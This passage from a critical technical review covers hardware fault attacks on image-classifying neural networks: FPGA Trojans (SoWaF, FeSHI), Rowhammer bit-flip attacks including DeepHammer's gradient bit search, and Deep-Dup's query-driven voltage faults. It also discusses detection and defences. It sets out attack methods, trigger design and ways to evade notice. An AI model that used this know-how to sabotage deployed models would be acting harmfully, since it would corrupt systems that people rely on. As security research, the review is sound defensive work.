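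Odetola and Hasan tested the Trojan in five layers of LeNet and LeNet-3D. In the first convolution it activated 5 to 9 times in each set of 200 images, and they report similar behaviour in the other layers. It slowed the network by at most 0.61%. But in the later convolutions it needed much more block memory, the storage built into an FPGA. Attacking LeNet's third convolution raised the number of memory blocks from 42 to 162, an increase of 285%, although the circuit then used about a third fewer look-up tables. The abstract gives a maximum increase of 2.36% in look-up tables, flip-flops and arithmetic units, but the results include a 3.2% increase in flip-flops.

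The results do not include the network's accuracy once the Trojan is active. Odetola and Hasan define effectiveness as the rate of triggering, so their experiments count activations, not wrong answers. They write that they adjusted the payload through several experiments to make misclassification likely, but they do not include those experiments in the results. Even if every activation caused an error, accuracy would fall by at most 4.5 percentage points.

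The best evidence that the payload would work comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *How Secure is Distributed Convolutional Neural Network on IoT Edge Devices?* (Mohammed, Odetola and Hasan, 2020). Mohammed and colleagues divided LeNet and the larger AlexNet among several Raspberry Pi computers, one of which belonged to the attacker. The attacker knew one layer's weights and its input and output feature maps. The researchers tried five ways of corrupting those weights, none of which requires knowing anything else. The results for some of the middle layers follow.

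| Change to the layer's weights | LeNet, second convolution | LeNet, first fully connected layer | AlexNet, fourth convolution | AlexNet, first fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by 0.6 | 99.6% | 100% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Multiply each by a random number | 97.3% | 99.9% | 81.4% | 92.9% |
| Swap the largest and smallest in each channel | 68.6% | 99.9% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Reverse every sign | 13.4% | 0% | 10.9% | 18.0% |
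| Replace all with random numbers of the same mean and variance | 12.6% | 2.4% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

Mohammed and colleagues call these percentages accuracy, but the figures probably measure how often the network still gave its original answer. AlexNet is far from 100% accurate on ImageNet, the dataset they used.

Multiplying all the weights by 0.6 has little effect because it shrinks the whole feature map by the same factor, apart from the biases. ReLU and pooling preserve that factor, so the class scores shrink together and the highest one usually remains the highest. Reversing the signs in the last layer turns the highest score into the lowest, and both networks then had 0% accuracy.

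SoWaF's shuffling is most like the last row of the table, because every weight it uses has a plausible size but comes from the wrong place. Most activations of the Trojan therefore seem likely to cause a wrong answer, at least when it is in a layer with many channels.

FeSHI's payload sets randomly chosen feature-map values to zero. Zeroing 29% of the values in LeNet's first convolution reduced accuracy by 10%, zeroing 67% reduced it by half, and zeroing 92% reduced it by 90%, to roughly the level of random guessing among ten classes. In the second convolution, the same reductions required zeroing 38%, 63% and 88% of the values.

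However, Odetola and colleagues got these figures by running the complete network on labelled images, which their attacker cannot do. They acknowledge that the attacker may not know where in the network the layer belongs, and present the analysis as a study of one example. A designer who has only the middle layers would have to guess how many values to erase.

The guess is not very important, because erasing too many values takes almost no extra hardware. In the first convolution, the payload that reduced accuracy by 90% used only 0.6% more look-up tables than the one that reduced it by 10%. The designer can therefore erase nearly everything, and Odetola and colleagues set 90% of the values to zero in the main hardware experiments. The missing knowledge is no great obstacle to an attacker who just wants wrong answers, though it would matter to one who wanted a small, controlled loss of accuracy.

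If the Trojan activates on 5–10% of images and ruins nine out of ten answers when it does, accuracy falls by roughly 4.5 to 9 percentage points. This estimate combines the payload and trigger results and assumes that the payload affects images with rare values like any others, which the experiments do not test.

Odetola and colleagues also understate the Trojan's overhead. They put the additional hardware and delay below 1% each, but their detailed results for LeNet show 5.0–6.8% more look-up tables and up to 7.15% more delay. The largest delay came from checking all 3,456 values in the first convolution. The delay in the second convolution was at most 2.2%. Some of the entries for LeNet-3D look too low. With the dynamic Trojan in its first fully connected layer, the circuit has exactly as many look-up tables and flip-flops as the clean one. Either the design software removed the Trojan or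 the entries are wrong.

### Hidden layers in the experiments, and very small networks

SoWaF and FeSHI both test Trojans in the first convolution, although that layer stays in-house under their threat model. The main figures come from that layer: the 5 to 9 activations for SoWaF, the 10 to 20 for FeSHI, and the estimates within 4.5%. A designer who had the first convolution would also have images to verify it with, so these figures apply to an attacker who knows more than the one in the threat model.

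This weakens the evidence but probably not the attack. The other scenarios place the Trojan deeper in the network, where the designer would see the same feature maps whether or not the owner revealed the images. Odetola and Hasan report similar trigger counts in those scenarios, and FeSHI's payload figures for the second convolution are close to those for the first.

The networks' small size is a more serious limitation. In the version of LeNet described at the beginning, the first and last layers together contain 1,006 of the 61,706 parameters, or 1.6%, so hiding them still leaves the designer with more than 98% of the parameters. LeNet's middle layers are also at most a few steps from the output, so an error has little chance to fade before reaching it.

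FeSHI's trigger should also work in larger networks, but with a narrower range. One of the middle convolutions in VGG-16 produces a feature map with 256 × 56 × 56 = 802,816 values, so a range with a 0.002% chance per value would activate the Trojan on almost every image. To activate it on 7.5% of images again, the designer would need a range that contains about one value in ten million. A dataset of 100 images would still contain about eight such values, so the range would be no harder to find than in LeNet. However, the circuit would have to check far more values, which might increase the delay accordingly.

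It is less clear how the payloads would behave. Networks such as ResNet have connections that carry feature maps past a group of layers, so part of the signal would bypass a corrupted layer. But in tests by Mohammed and colleagues, AlexNet did no better than LeNet against sign reversal and random replacement. The Memory Trojan also ruined a ResNet by erasing a far smaller share of the feature-map values than FeSHI needs in LeNet, although it erased values in every convolutional layer, not just one.

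### Whether earlier attacks needed the whole network

Odetola and Hasan justify their threat model by writing that most hardware and firmware attacks require full knowledge of the architecture. They cite four works, two of them by Clements and Lao. The other two, *Musical Chair* and *CoEdge*, present methods for sharing a network's work among several devices rather than attacks, so citing them was probably a mistake. Their comparison table offers better support, since it lists three earlier attacks as needing the full architecture.

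FeSHI's table lists the Memory Trojan as requiring knowledge of the full architecture and changing the network's weights. SoWaF's table correctly lists it as doing neither.

These tables record what the earlier papers assumed the attacker knew, not what the attacks require. FeSHI, for example, uses essentially the same trigger as the Input Interception Attack, but without the knowledge that attack assumed and did not need. The tables therefore show that most of the listed papers gave their attackers the whole network, but not that most such attacks would fail without it. Odetola and colleagues go further and call it impossible to get full access to a CNN's architecture in the real world, but in the group's own 2019 scenario the owner gives it to the designer.

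The Memory Trojan also casts doubt on the claim in SoWaF's abstract to be first. Its conclusion claims only to be the first attack on FPGAs by someone without knowledge of the first layers, the datasets or the final classification layer. Nothing in SoWaF's table contradicts this narrower claim.

Before SoWaF, Mohammed and colleagues had described an attacker who holds a middle part of the network and does not know the full architecture, the input image or the final class. In their scenario, as in SoWaF, the machines at both ends of the network are trustworthy. But Mohammed and colleagues described the trigger only vaguely and ran the attacks in software. SoWaF adds an FPGA implementation and a method for finding a trigger in the verification data.

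### Later work on divided networks

Later research by the group and others has mostly studied networks that run split across several devices, where the attacker controls one device and adds noise to the feature maps that pass through it. *Security Analysis of Capsule Network Inference using Horizontal Collaboration* (2021) applies this attack to capsule networks, relatives of CNNs whose units output small vectors instead of single numbers. It compares an attacker who has only one layer and adds Gaussian noise to its feature map with an attacker who also has the layers after it and can use their gradients to choose the most harmful noise. In both cases it measures the whole model's accuracy, which SoWaF's experiments did not. *SHEATH* (Asif, Kazmi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy loss of 62% from this kind of attack on capsule networks.

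This kind of noise can be easy to notice. Patel, Hasan and Rahman (2024) point out in *Detection and Mitigation of Subtle Feature-map Attacks* that ReLU fills feature maps with zeros, which makes many existing attacks more visible. A defender who already knew what the network's feature maps normally look like could detect the attacks with 95% accuracy, with an overhead of about 2%.

FeSHI's payload would probably stand out as well. If half the values in a feature map are already zero, erasing 90% of all its values at random leaves 95% at zero. SoWaF might be harder to spot. If it swaps whole kernels, as the channel counts in its results suggest, the feature map contains the same values in a different order. A check on the overall mean or the number of zeros would not detect the change, so the defender would have to compare individual channels.

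Asif and colleagues assume nearly the same attacker as the 2020 paper, one who can see the inputs, outputs and parameters of the layers on one device, but they also allow for several compromised devices at once. Their defence runs a smaller copy of the suspect layer on a trusted device and compares the two outputs, so the defender must know that layer but not the rest of the network. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) covers networks split between a device and a server, where an attacker can change the feature maps sent between them. That attacker does not have to build any part of the network.

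## Rowhammer with and without knowledge of the weights: the blind attacker and DeepHammer

Third-party designers always know the weights of the layers they build, but a Rowhammer attacker may know nothing about the network. How much this lack of knowledge limits the attacker depends mainly on the number format of the weights. An attacker can ruin a network with floating-point weights without knowing any of them. Random bit flips do very little damage to a network with 8-bit weights, so researchers turned to attacks that assume full knowledge of the network.

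### How many floating-point parameters are vulnerable

Hong and colleagues examined 19 networks for three image datasets. In the eight that read handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured the relative accuracy drop:

(accuracy before the flip − accuracy after it) / accuracy before the flip

A parameter counted as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits caused a drop of more than 0.1. Flipping every bit in VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days. For VGG16 and four other large ImageNet networks, the study instead sampled 20,000 parameters and flipped only the top exponent bit of each. This may miss some vulnerable parameters, so the figures for these networks are conservative.

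They estimate that 40–50% of a network's parameters are vulnerable, meaning that a single bit flip in any one of them can cause such a drop. In a version of LeNet, 28,879 of the 61,706 parameters (47%) were vulnerable. Each of the 19 networks also had at least one parameter in which a single flip removed more than 90% of the network's accuracy.

The share is close to half because about half of all weights are negative. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes any weight enormous, whatever its sign. But an enormous negative weight usually produces an enormous negative sum, and ReLU stops the damage by replacing that sum with zero. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with PReLU, a similar function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share of one digit-reading network rose from 50% to 99%. Capping the values in feature maps, by contrast, protects many parameters. In the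 networks where Hong and colleagues compared the two flip directions, they found that flips from 1 to 0 never caused a drop above 0.1, because such a flip in the exponent makes a weight smaller.

### What aim and knowledge are each worth

Hong and colleagues estimated how often a single bit flip in VGG16 would cause a drop above 0.1, both for an attacker who can aim the flip (surgical) and for one who can't (blind).

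| Attacker | Success per flip |
|---|---|
| Surgical, knows the weights | About 100% |
| Surgical, does not know the network | 42.1% |
| Blind, with or without knowledge | 1.32% |

A surgical attacker who does not know the network can still target the top exponent bit of some parameter, and 42.1% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable to a flip of that bit. A blind attacker may hit any of a parameter's 32 bits, so the estimated chance of success per flip is 42.1% divided by 32, or 1.32%. Being able to choose the bit therefore multiplies the chance of success by 32, and also knowing the weights multiplies it by less than 2.5 more. A blind attacker may still succeed, because Rowhammer can flip many bits. If each flip inside the parameters independently has a 1.32% chance of success, about 52 flips give an even chance that at least one succeeds.

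Knowledge of the weights helps far more when the attacker wants one particular error. In a digit-reading network with 21,840 parameters, Hong and colleagues found 141 in which a bit flip made the network read a chosen image of a 4 as a 6 while reducing its accuracy by less than 5%. An attacker choosing parameters at random would pick one of these about 0.6% of the time.

### The blind attack on VGG16

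Hong and colleagues simulated the blind attacker. They took bit flips that other researchers had recorded on 12 real memory setups and applied them to the memory of a program classifying images with VGG16. They made 25 runs for each setup and stopped a run if nothing had happened after 300 hammering attempts.

On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs in each memory setup succeeded, or about 187 of 300 overall. The results depended heavily on the memory. The setup with the most cells that flip from 0 to 1 (21,538) had 24 successes. The one with the fewest (1,365) had a single success, in which one flip cut the network's accuracy by more than 99.9%, and its other 24 runs reached the limit.

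Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program, although flips could land in its code as well as its data. VGG16's parameters take up about 550 megabytes, so they fill most of the program's memory, and a stray flip will usually hit one of them. This helps the blind attacker, but the result may not hold for a small network inside a large program.

Hong and colleagues claim in their abstract that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model, and their experiment supports this. But the attacker does need some control over the machine. The simulation confined all flips to the victim's program, whereas real flips could also corrupt the operating system or the attacker's own data. Hong and colleagues reply that an attacker with limited knowledge of how the system allocates memory can keep the flips close to the victim. That is plausible, but such an attacker is blind only to where a flip lands within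 the victim's program.

They had planned to run the attack on a physical machine, but decided that results from their own memory chips would not generalise. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) later carried out a related attack on a real graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched off. They found eight weak bits in the parts of its memory they tested, and used four of them against the same five ImageNet architectures, this time with 16-bit floating-point weights. Before each attempt, they shifted the weights by a random distance so that the weak bit would hit a different weight.

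Two of the four bits matched the top exponent bit of a weight. With either of them, the most damaging of 50 attempts reduced the networks' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%. For one of the two, the average relative drop in accuracy passed 99% after eight attempts. The other two bits fell in the mantissa, and flipping them had almost no effect. The attack on 32-bit weights did little harm because none of the weak bits matched the top exponent bit in that format.

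Lin and colleagues' attacker resembles the surgical attacker who does not know the network, because the position of the flip within a weight is fixed but which weight it hits is left to chance. Their results show that this is enough for the attack to work on real hardware. They found no flips on two other NVIDIA processors, so the attack depends on the memory as much as it did in the simulation.

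### What 8-bit weights change

Hong and colleagues repeated their test on a quantized LeNet. In the floating-point version, 30,686 of 62,598 parameters were vulnerable. In the 8-bit version, none of the 62,600 parameters was vulnerable. Before any attack, the 8-bit version's accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points lower than the floating-point version's.

The test covered only single flips in one small network, so several flips together might still do damage. The result also depends on the number format. This version stored every layer's parameters as integers from 0 to 255, so it apparently lacked the 32-bit biases that quantized networks normally keep. Another version, with nearly all weights reduced to +1 or −1, had 623 vulnerable parameters. Of these, 570 were in the last layer or in the first convolution, which that method leaves at higher precision.

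Larger networks also tolerate random flips in their 8-bit weights. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in a quantized ResNet-18, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) got the same result with ResNet-20. More recently, Abumandour and colleagues flipped up to 64 random bits in ten quantized models, including language models, and the median accuracy of most of them hardly changed.

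### Searching for the bits that matter

Rakin, He and Fan designed a search for the few bits that do serious damage. Its aim is to find

max [ *L*(*f*(*x*; *B̂*), *t*) − *L*(*f*(*x*; *B*), *t*) ], subject to *D*(*B̂*, *B*) ≤ *N*

Here *B* is the stored bits of the network's weights, and *B̂* is the same bits after the attack. *D* is the number of bits that differ between them, and *N* is the largest number of flips allowed. *L* is the loss, *x* is a batch of images, and *t* is the original network's output for those images, so the attacker can use unlabelled images.

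Trying every combination is impossible. ResNet-18 has 93.5 million weight bits, and there are about 10<sup>94</sup> ways to choose 13 of them. The search therefore builds up its list one flip at a time, on a private copy of the network:

1. In each layer, it finds the bit with the steepest slope, meaning the one to which the loss is most sensitive. If changing that bit should raise the loss, the search flips it, runs the images, records the new loss and restores the bit.
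2. It compares the recorded losses and keeps the flip from the layer where the loss was highest.
3. It recalculates all the slopes, since the flip has changed the network, and starts again.

The slope for a bit follows from the slope for its weight. An 8-bit weight has the value

*w* = *S*(−128*b*<sub>7</sub> + 64*b*<sub>6</sub> + … + 2*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>0</sub>),

so the loss is 64 times as sensitive to *b*<sub>6</sub> as to *b*<sub>0</sub>. Take the weight 0.15625 from the earlier example, which the network stores as 20, or 00010100. Flipping its top bit lowers the weight by about 1.01. If the loss rises when this weight falls, that flip does harm. If the loss falls instead, the same flip would improve the network's answers, and the most harmful choice would be the bit worth 64, which raises the weight by about 0.50. An attacker who does not know the direction of the slope cannot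 tell which of these flips to make. Slopes are only accurate for small changes, and these changes are large, so it helps that the search also runs the images to see what a flip really does.

The slope for a single weight depends on the entire network. Suppose that a layer computes *y* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*. By the chain rule,

∂*L*/∂*w<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* × ∂*L*/∂*y*.

In a convolution, the slope is the sum of such products over all positions. The first factor, *x<sub>i</sub>*, is a value in the layer's input feature map, so it depends on the image and all the earlier layers. The second factor, ∂*L*/∂*y*, is the effect of the layer's output on the loss, which depends on all the later layers. To rank the bits of one middle layer, the attacker therefore also needs the weights of the other layers and some realistic images. The third-party designer in *SoWaF* would know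 *x<sub>i</sub>* from the verification dataset but could not calculate ∂*L*/∂*y*. Missing weights can make both factors wrong. B3FA, a later attack for someone who has only some of the weights, ranks weights by their size instead.

The search needs the network's weights but only a small amount of data. Rakin and colleagues normally used 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet, but the attack was only slightly weaker with 16 ImageNet images. The attacker had no training data and no information about how the owner had trained the network.

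Thirteen flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from about 70% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. AlexNet took 17 flips, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 took 11 each. These are medians of five runs. It also mattered which layer the flips were in. In VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, 20 flips in the first convolution reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an early error grows as it passes through the later layers, though in ResNets the chosen bits were spread more evenly.

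### DeepHammer on real memory

Rakin and colleagues assumed that the attacker could flip any bit, not only those in weak cells. In *DeepHammer*, Yao and colleagues adapted the search to real memory by recording the weak cells in an ordinary desktop computer and skipping any bit that none of these cells could flip.

They attacked 12 quantized networks, covering 11 architectures because they trained VGG-11 on two datasets. All 12 fell to around random-guess accuracy or below with between 2 and 24 flips. These are six of the results:

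| Network and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random guessing | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 72.0% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 2 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 10.3% | 10% | 3 |
| VGG-11, spoken commands | 96.4% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 10.8% | 10% | 13 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 10.9% | 10% | 21 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.5% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 24 |

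In the clearest comparison, 21 chosen flips destroyed ResNet-20, while 100 random flips reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. The choice of bits mattered so much that additional flips in other places reduced the damage. Once the weak cells had been recorded, the attack took less than ten minutes on every network.

The limits of real memory made the attack harder. ResNet-18 took 24 flips, compared with 13 when the attacker could flip any bit, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 took 23 each instead of 11. Yao and colleagues' memory was unusually vulnerable, with about 600,000 bits that could flip. When they limited the search to 0.1% of these bits, the attack still defeated AlexNet and VGG-11 but failed on VGG-16 and ResNet-20, even though the attacker knew every weight.

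After the attack, Yao and colleagues' networks have random-guess accuracy because they put almost every input into the same class, which is correct 10% of the time if there are ten equally common classes. The attacker can influence which class this is by choosing the images used in the search. When all of them came from one class, 18 flips made ResNet-20 assign 99.6% of all test images to that class. So the attacker can choose the wrong answer, but this requires examples from the chosen class and makes the network misclassify images from the other classes.

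### Whether the attacker could know the weights

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker needs the architecture, the weights and a batch of test data. They assume that the weights are available because many services use public pretrained models and attackers can extract private weights through side channels.

The first reason holds when a service runs a public model unchanged. Five of the 12 networks in *DeepHammer* were public ImageNet models that Yao and colleagues had quantized without further training. But owners often fine-tune a public model, training it further on their own data. Yao and colleagues mention this practice as a reason why architectures are easy to find out, but they don't discuss how it affects the weights. When Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned six quantized CNNs, up to 40% of the 8-bit weights changed. Flipping bits chosen from the public version might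 still do some damage, since most weights stay the same.

Some owners freeze the early layers of a public model and retrain only the rest. Hong and colleagues tried this with floating-point networks that recognise traffic signs and flowers, freezing the first ten layers of a public network. Every vulnerable parameter they found in those layers of the public network was also vulnerable after retraining. This is good evidence that a public model can reveal weaknesses in a private one. It is weaker evidence that DeepHammer could use a public model in this way, because the gradients in the frozen layers depend on the retrained layers after them.

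The second reason had little support in 2020. A year later, all three of DeepHammer's authors co-wrote *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021), which says that side channels had until then revealed architectures but not detailed weights. It mentions one attack that recovered a whole network by reading unencrypted traffic inside a computer, but does not count this as a side channel. *DeepSteal* then uses Rowhammer to read weights, by observing how the victim's data affects bit flips in the attacker's own memory. This method recovers only some of the weight bits. An attacker who had 90% of the bits of an 8-bit VGG-11 would still be missing about 106 million.

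Later attacks have recovered complete weights, but under conditions that a Rowhammer attacker would rarely meet. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) measured the electromagnetic signals from two small NVIDIA computers. The attacker must already know the architecture, open the device to place a probe inside and, for 8-bit weights, also choose the inputs. Recording took between one and ten days, and the analysis took five or six minutes per weight. At five minutes each, processing the 11.7 million weights of ResNet-18 one after another would take 111 years, although the work divides easily among many computers. The attack could be worthwhile against a mass-produced device, since opening one copy would reveal the weights of all the others, but it would not help someone who only rents space on the victim's server.

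In *DeepHammer*, the attacker can open the victim's weight file in read-only mode, and the attack as built relies on this access to flip the right bits. Anyone with that access can read the weights, so the assumption of full knowledge is consistent with the rest of the attack. An owner who denied other users access to the file would probably stop this version of the attack, even if the weights were public.

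Quantization therefore made knowledge of the network valuable to attackers who flip bits in the weights, but not to every Rowhammer attacker. CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, targets the parameters that stay at high precision and reduces quantized networks to random guessing without the attacker knowing any weights.

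## Deep-Dup: using queries in place of the architecture

An attacker without the weights cannot test faults on a private copy of the network, but can try them on the victim's network and see how its outputs change. Deep-Dup (Rakin et al., USENIX Security 2021) works this way. The attacker does not need to know the architecture, weights or gradients, but has to send the victim a great many images.

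### Loading a weight twice

Deep-Dup's attacker and victim share an FPGA. The victim's network is too large for on-chip memory, so its weights stay in external memory and the chip loads them layer by layer as it classifies an image. One package of data arrives in each clock cycle, and Rakin and colleagues treat each package as one weight.

When the attacker's power-drawing circuit makes the shared voltage dip, signals on the chip slow down, but the clock has a separate supply and keeps its pace. The chip may then read a late package twice and miss the one after it, so that

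*ŵ*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *w*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight in package *i* and *ŵ*<sub>*i*+1</sub> is the value that the chip ends up with for the next one.

The attacker chooses where each fault occurs but not the new value, which is a copy of an ordinary weight, usually from the same layer. Most of these faults therefore do little harm. Fifty at random places lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit VGG-11 from 90.23% to 90.07%, while fifty at places chosen by Deep-Dup's search lowered it to 10.92%. Gradient-based bit search needed only 28 bit flips to do about the same damage, probably because flipping a weight's top bit changes it more than overwriting it with its neighbour's value does.

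The weights in external memory stay correct, so comparing them with a clean copy would not reveal the attack. However, the attacker has to repeat the faults every time the chip loads the weights.

### Searching without gradients

In symbols, the untargeted objective is

max E<sub>*x*</sub> [ *L*(*f*(*x*; *Ŵ*), *t*) ],

where *Ŵ* stands for the altered weights and *t* for the correct answers to the test images *x*. For the targeted objective, all the images come from one class. The attacker wants to reach either objective with as few faults as possible.

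Deep-Dup uses differential evolution, a general optimisation method that produces new candidates by combining existing ones. Researchers had already used evolutionary searches to find altered images that fool a network, as the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes. Here the candidates are places to inject a fault. In the black-box version, each place is a number *p* between 0 and 1 that gives a position in the whole stream of weights, so 0.5 is halfway through. One round of the search goes as follows:

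1. The attacker picks 100 places at random. For each one, the attacker injects a fault there while the victim's network classifies some test images, reads the scores and calculates the loss.
2. The attacker takes the first of the 100 places and proposes four alternatives to it. The simplest rule is *p*<sub>new</sub> = *p*<sub>*a*</sub> + α(*p*<sub>*b*</sub> − *p*<sub>*c*</sub>), where *a*, *b* and *c* are randomly chosen members of the group and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Two of the other rules also use the best place found so far. If a result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the attacker keeps the old value.
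3. The attacker tests the alternatives on the victim in the same way and keeps whichever of the five places gives the highest loss. The attacker then repeats this for the other 99 places.
4. The place with the highest loss becomes a permanent part of the attack. The next round starts with that fault already in effect.

Suppose the three chosen places are 0.30, 0.62 and 0.50, and α is 0.5. The new place is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.62 − 0.50) = 0.36, which is roughly the 8.3-millionth weight in a network with 23 million weights.

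If a fault at place *i* changes a weight only slightly, the loss changes by about (*w*<sub>*i*</sub> − *w*<sub>*i*+1</sub>) × ∂*L*/∂*w*<sub>*i*+1</sub>. An attacker with the weights can calculate both factors. Deep-Dup's black-box attacker can measure their combined effect from the victim's scores without knowing either one.

Queries also show whether a fault worked, which a private copy of the network can't. Rakin and colleagues' two power-drawing circuits succeeded in about 85% and 59% of attempts. A white-box attacker has to estimate that rate and include it in the simulation. In the black-box search, locations where faults often fail tend to score badly and drop out.

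The contribution of the evolutionary part is less clear. In a test on ResNet-20, a single rule improved on the existing place 77–80% of the time, while a random draw would do so about half the time. With all four rules the figure was 86%, but the best of four random draws would beat the existing place 80% of the time. Rakin and colleagues also sent the weights in a shuffled but fixed order, which should separate neighbouring weights that behave alike. The attack then took 26 faults instead of 28. Testing many places may therefore matter more than the rule for combining them. The paper has no comparison with a random search that tests as many places, which would have settled this.

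### Black-box and white-box results

Each round adds one fault, so the number of faults is also the number of rounds. Rakin and colleagues report the median of three runs. They ran the black-box attack on ResNet-50, which classifies images, and YOLOv2, which finds objects in photographs. The last column of the table is an upper estimate that allows 500 trials per round: 100 for the initial places, then four for each place.

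| Network and target | White-box rounds | Black-box rounds | Black-box trials on the victim, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, "ostrich" | 25 | 26 | 13,000 |
| YOLOv2, all objects | 20 | 30 | 15,000 |
| YOLOv2, "person" | 20 | 20 | 10,000 |
| YOLOv2, "car" | 12 | 18 | 9,000 |
| YOLOv2, "bowl" | 10 | 15 | 7,500 |
| YOLOv2, "sandwich" | 5 | 6 | 3,000 |

In both settings, ResNet-50 misclassified every ostrich in the test after faults in a tiny fraction of its 23 million weights. Different versions of the paper give the number of faulted weights in the white-box setting as either 20 or 25. The attacker used some of the ostrich images for the search and measured success on the rest. If the images came from ImageNet's usual test set, which has 50 per class, the 100% success rate was measured on about 25 photographs.

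YOLOv2's overall precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.43 to 0.04 in the white-box attack and 0.06 in the black-box attack. In the black-box attack, precision for individual classes fell from 0.33–0.60 to 0.01–0.06.

So the attacker without the architecture or weights needed at most ten more faults. But the white-box search also started each round with 500 places instead of 100, so this comparison does not isolate the value of knowing the network. The white-box attacker could test more places because they did so on a private copy, without risk.

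Deep-Dup's most striking result comes from a white-box attack. A single fault reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy on ImageNet from 70.8% to 0.19% (the abstract gives about two faults), and a single fault also made it misclassify every lesser panda. Finding where to inject such a fault could take up to 2,500 trials. The paper reports no black-box attack on MobileNetV2, but this result is easy to mistake for one because the introduction mentions it right after the black-box attack on ostriches.

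There is also no black-box result for destroying an ImageNet classifier's overall accuracy. In the white-box setting, doing so took 106 faults for ResNet-18 and 180 for ResNet-50, far more than the targeted attacks needed. Making a network fail on all thousand classes requires more damage than making it fail on one, even though the attacker doesn't have to target a particular class.

The targeted attacks were not very selective either. While stopping ResNet-50 from recognizing ostriches, the black-box attack reduced its overall accuracy from 73% to 47%, and the white-box attack reduced it to 30%.

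### What the black-box attacker still has

The black-box attacker gets a good deal of information from the victim's answers and the sample of test data. The attacker needs the victim's scores for the test images and the correct labels to calculate the loss. A targeted attack also requires images from the target class.

If the victim returned only the winning class, the attacker could count wrong answers instead. But many faults shift the scores without changing any answer, so with a few dozen images, most places would have the same count in the early rounds. For attacks that alter images, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) likewise describes attackers who see scores as generally stronger than those who see only labels.

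The attacker also has to know whether the chip is loading weights or images, and when each transfer starts and ends. Without this timing, the attacker cannot use a position in the stream of weights. Rakin and colleagues class this as knowledge of the hardware, separate from knowledge of the network. Their attacker gets it through a side channel, using a voltage sensor built into the attacker's own part of the chip. Loading weights takes little power, so it appears in the readings as a steady stretch between the layers' computations.

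The weights must also load in the same order each time, though the attacker doesn't need to know that order. When Rakin and colleagues reshuffled ResNet-20's weights before every transmission, its accuracy was still 53% after 180 faults. That is oddly low compared with the 88% after 180 random faults, because a position found in one loading should hold a different weight in the next. Perhaps the shuffling kept each layer's weights together, so the search could still learn which layers were sensitive.

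In Hong and colleagues' terms, this attacker is surgical and starts out knowing nothing about the network. A few arbitrary faults would do little damage to a network with 8-bit weights, but Deep-Dup shows that the attacker can use queries to make up for the missing knowledge. Rakin and colleagues go too far when they write that all earlier work on corrupting weights was white-box. They cite Hong and colleagues as an example, but the blind attacker in that work needed no knowledge of the network and no queries. However, that attack relied on floating-point weights and could not target a particular class.

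### The number of queries and the risk of detection

Rakin and colleagues do not give a total number of queries. The attack on ostriches took 26 rounds, or up to 13,000 trials. That is up to 13,000 queries with one image per trial, or 325,000 with 25 images, the batch size they state for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. The test board took roughly 0.6 seconds per image, so the search would last between about two hours and a little over two days. Destroying ResNet-50's overall accuracy would take more than two weeks if the black-box search needed 180 rounds, as the white-box search did.

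Attacks that alter an image to fool a network usually need hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024). Deep-Dup needs many more, but its faults can affect every image of the class for as long as the attacker repeats them, whereas an altered image fools the network only once.

Rakin and colleagues argue that it would be extremely difficult for a defender to notice the voltage dips. Each dip lasts about 50 nanoseconds and follows no fixed pattern. In their measurements, YOLOv2's own power use usually caused larger swings than the attack did.

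Deep-Dup does not discuss the queries, which seem much easier to notice. The attacker has to send the same few images again and again, and the answers keep changing. A working classifier normally gives the same image the same scores every time, so an owner who logged the queries would have strong evidence of a fault. The attacker could spread the queries over several accounts or a longer period, but would need more test data to avoid repeating images. Once the search is over, the attacker doesn't need to send any more queries.

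### Whether the fault works on other chips

Deep-Dup's experiments ran on one type of board. Two other groups tried voltage attacks on neural networks and could not change the networks' answers under normal conditions.

Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Neighbors From Hell*, attacked an accelerator running MobileNet-V1 on a large Intel FPGA. At the accelerator's safe clock speed, their strongest attack did not reduce its accuracy over 50,000 images. The attack also had no effect at a clock speed 18% higher. One reason is that chip-design software leaves a margin for slow signals. In their test circuits, this margin averaged 13% of the longest delay.

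This accelerator kept all its weights on the chip, so there was no weight loading to disrupt. Boutros and colleagues point out that Deep-Dup would not be effective against such designs, which they say are common in cloud FPGAs. Their own attack disturbed the calculations instead, and they did not search for the most harmful moments to do so. Their result is therefore consistent with Deep-Dup but limits where Deep-Dup applies.

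Boutros and colleagues also object that standard checks on customers' designs would reject Deep-Dup's power-drawing circuit. The final version of Deep-Dup partly answers this with a second circuit that passes those checks but is less reliable, with the 59% success rate.

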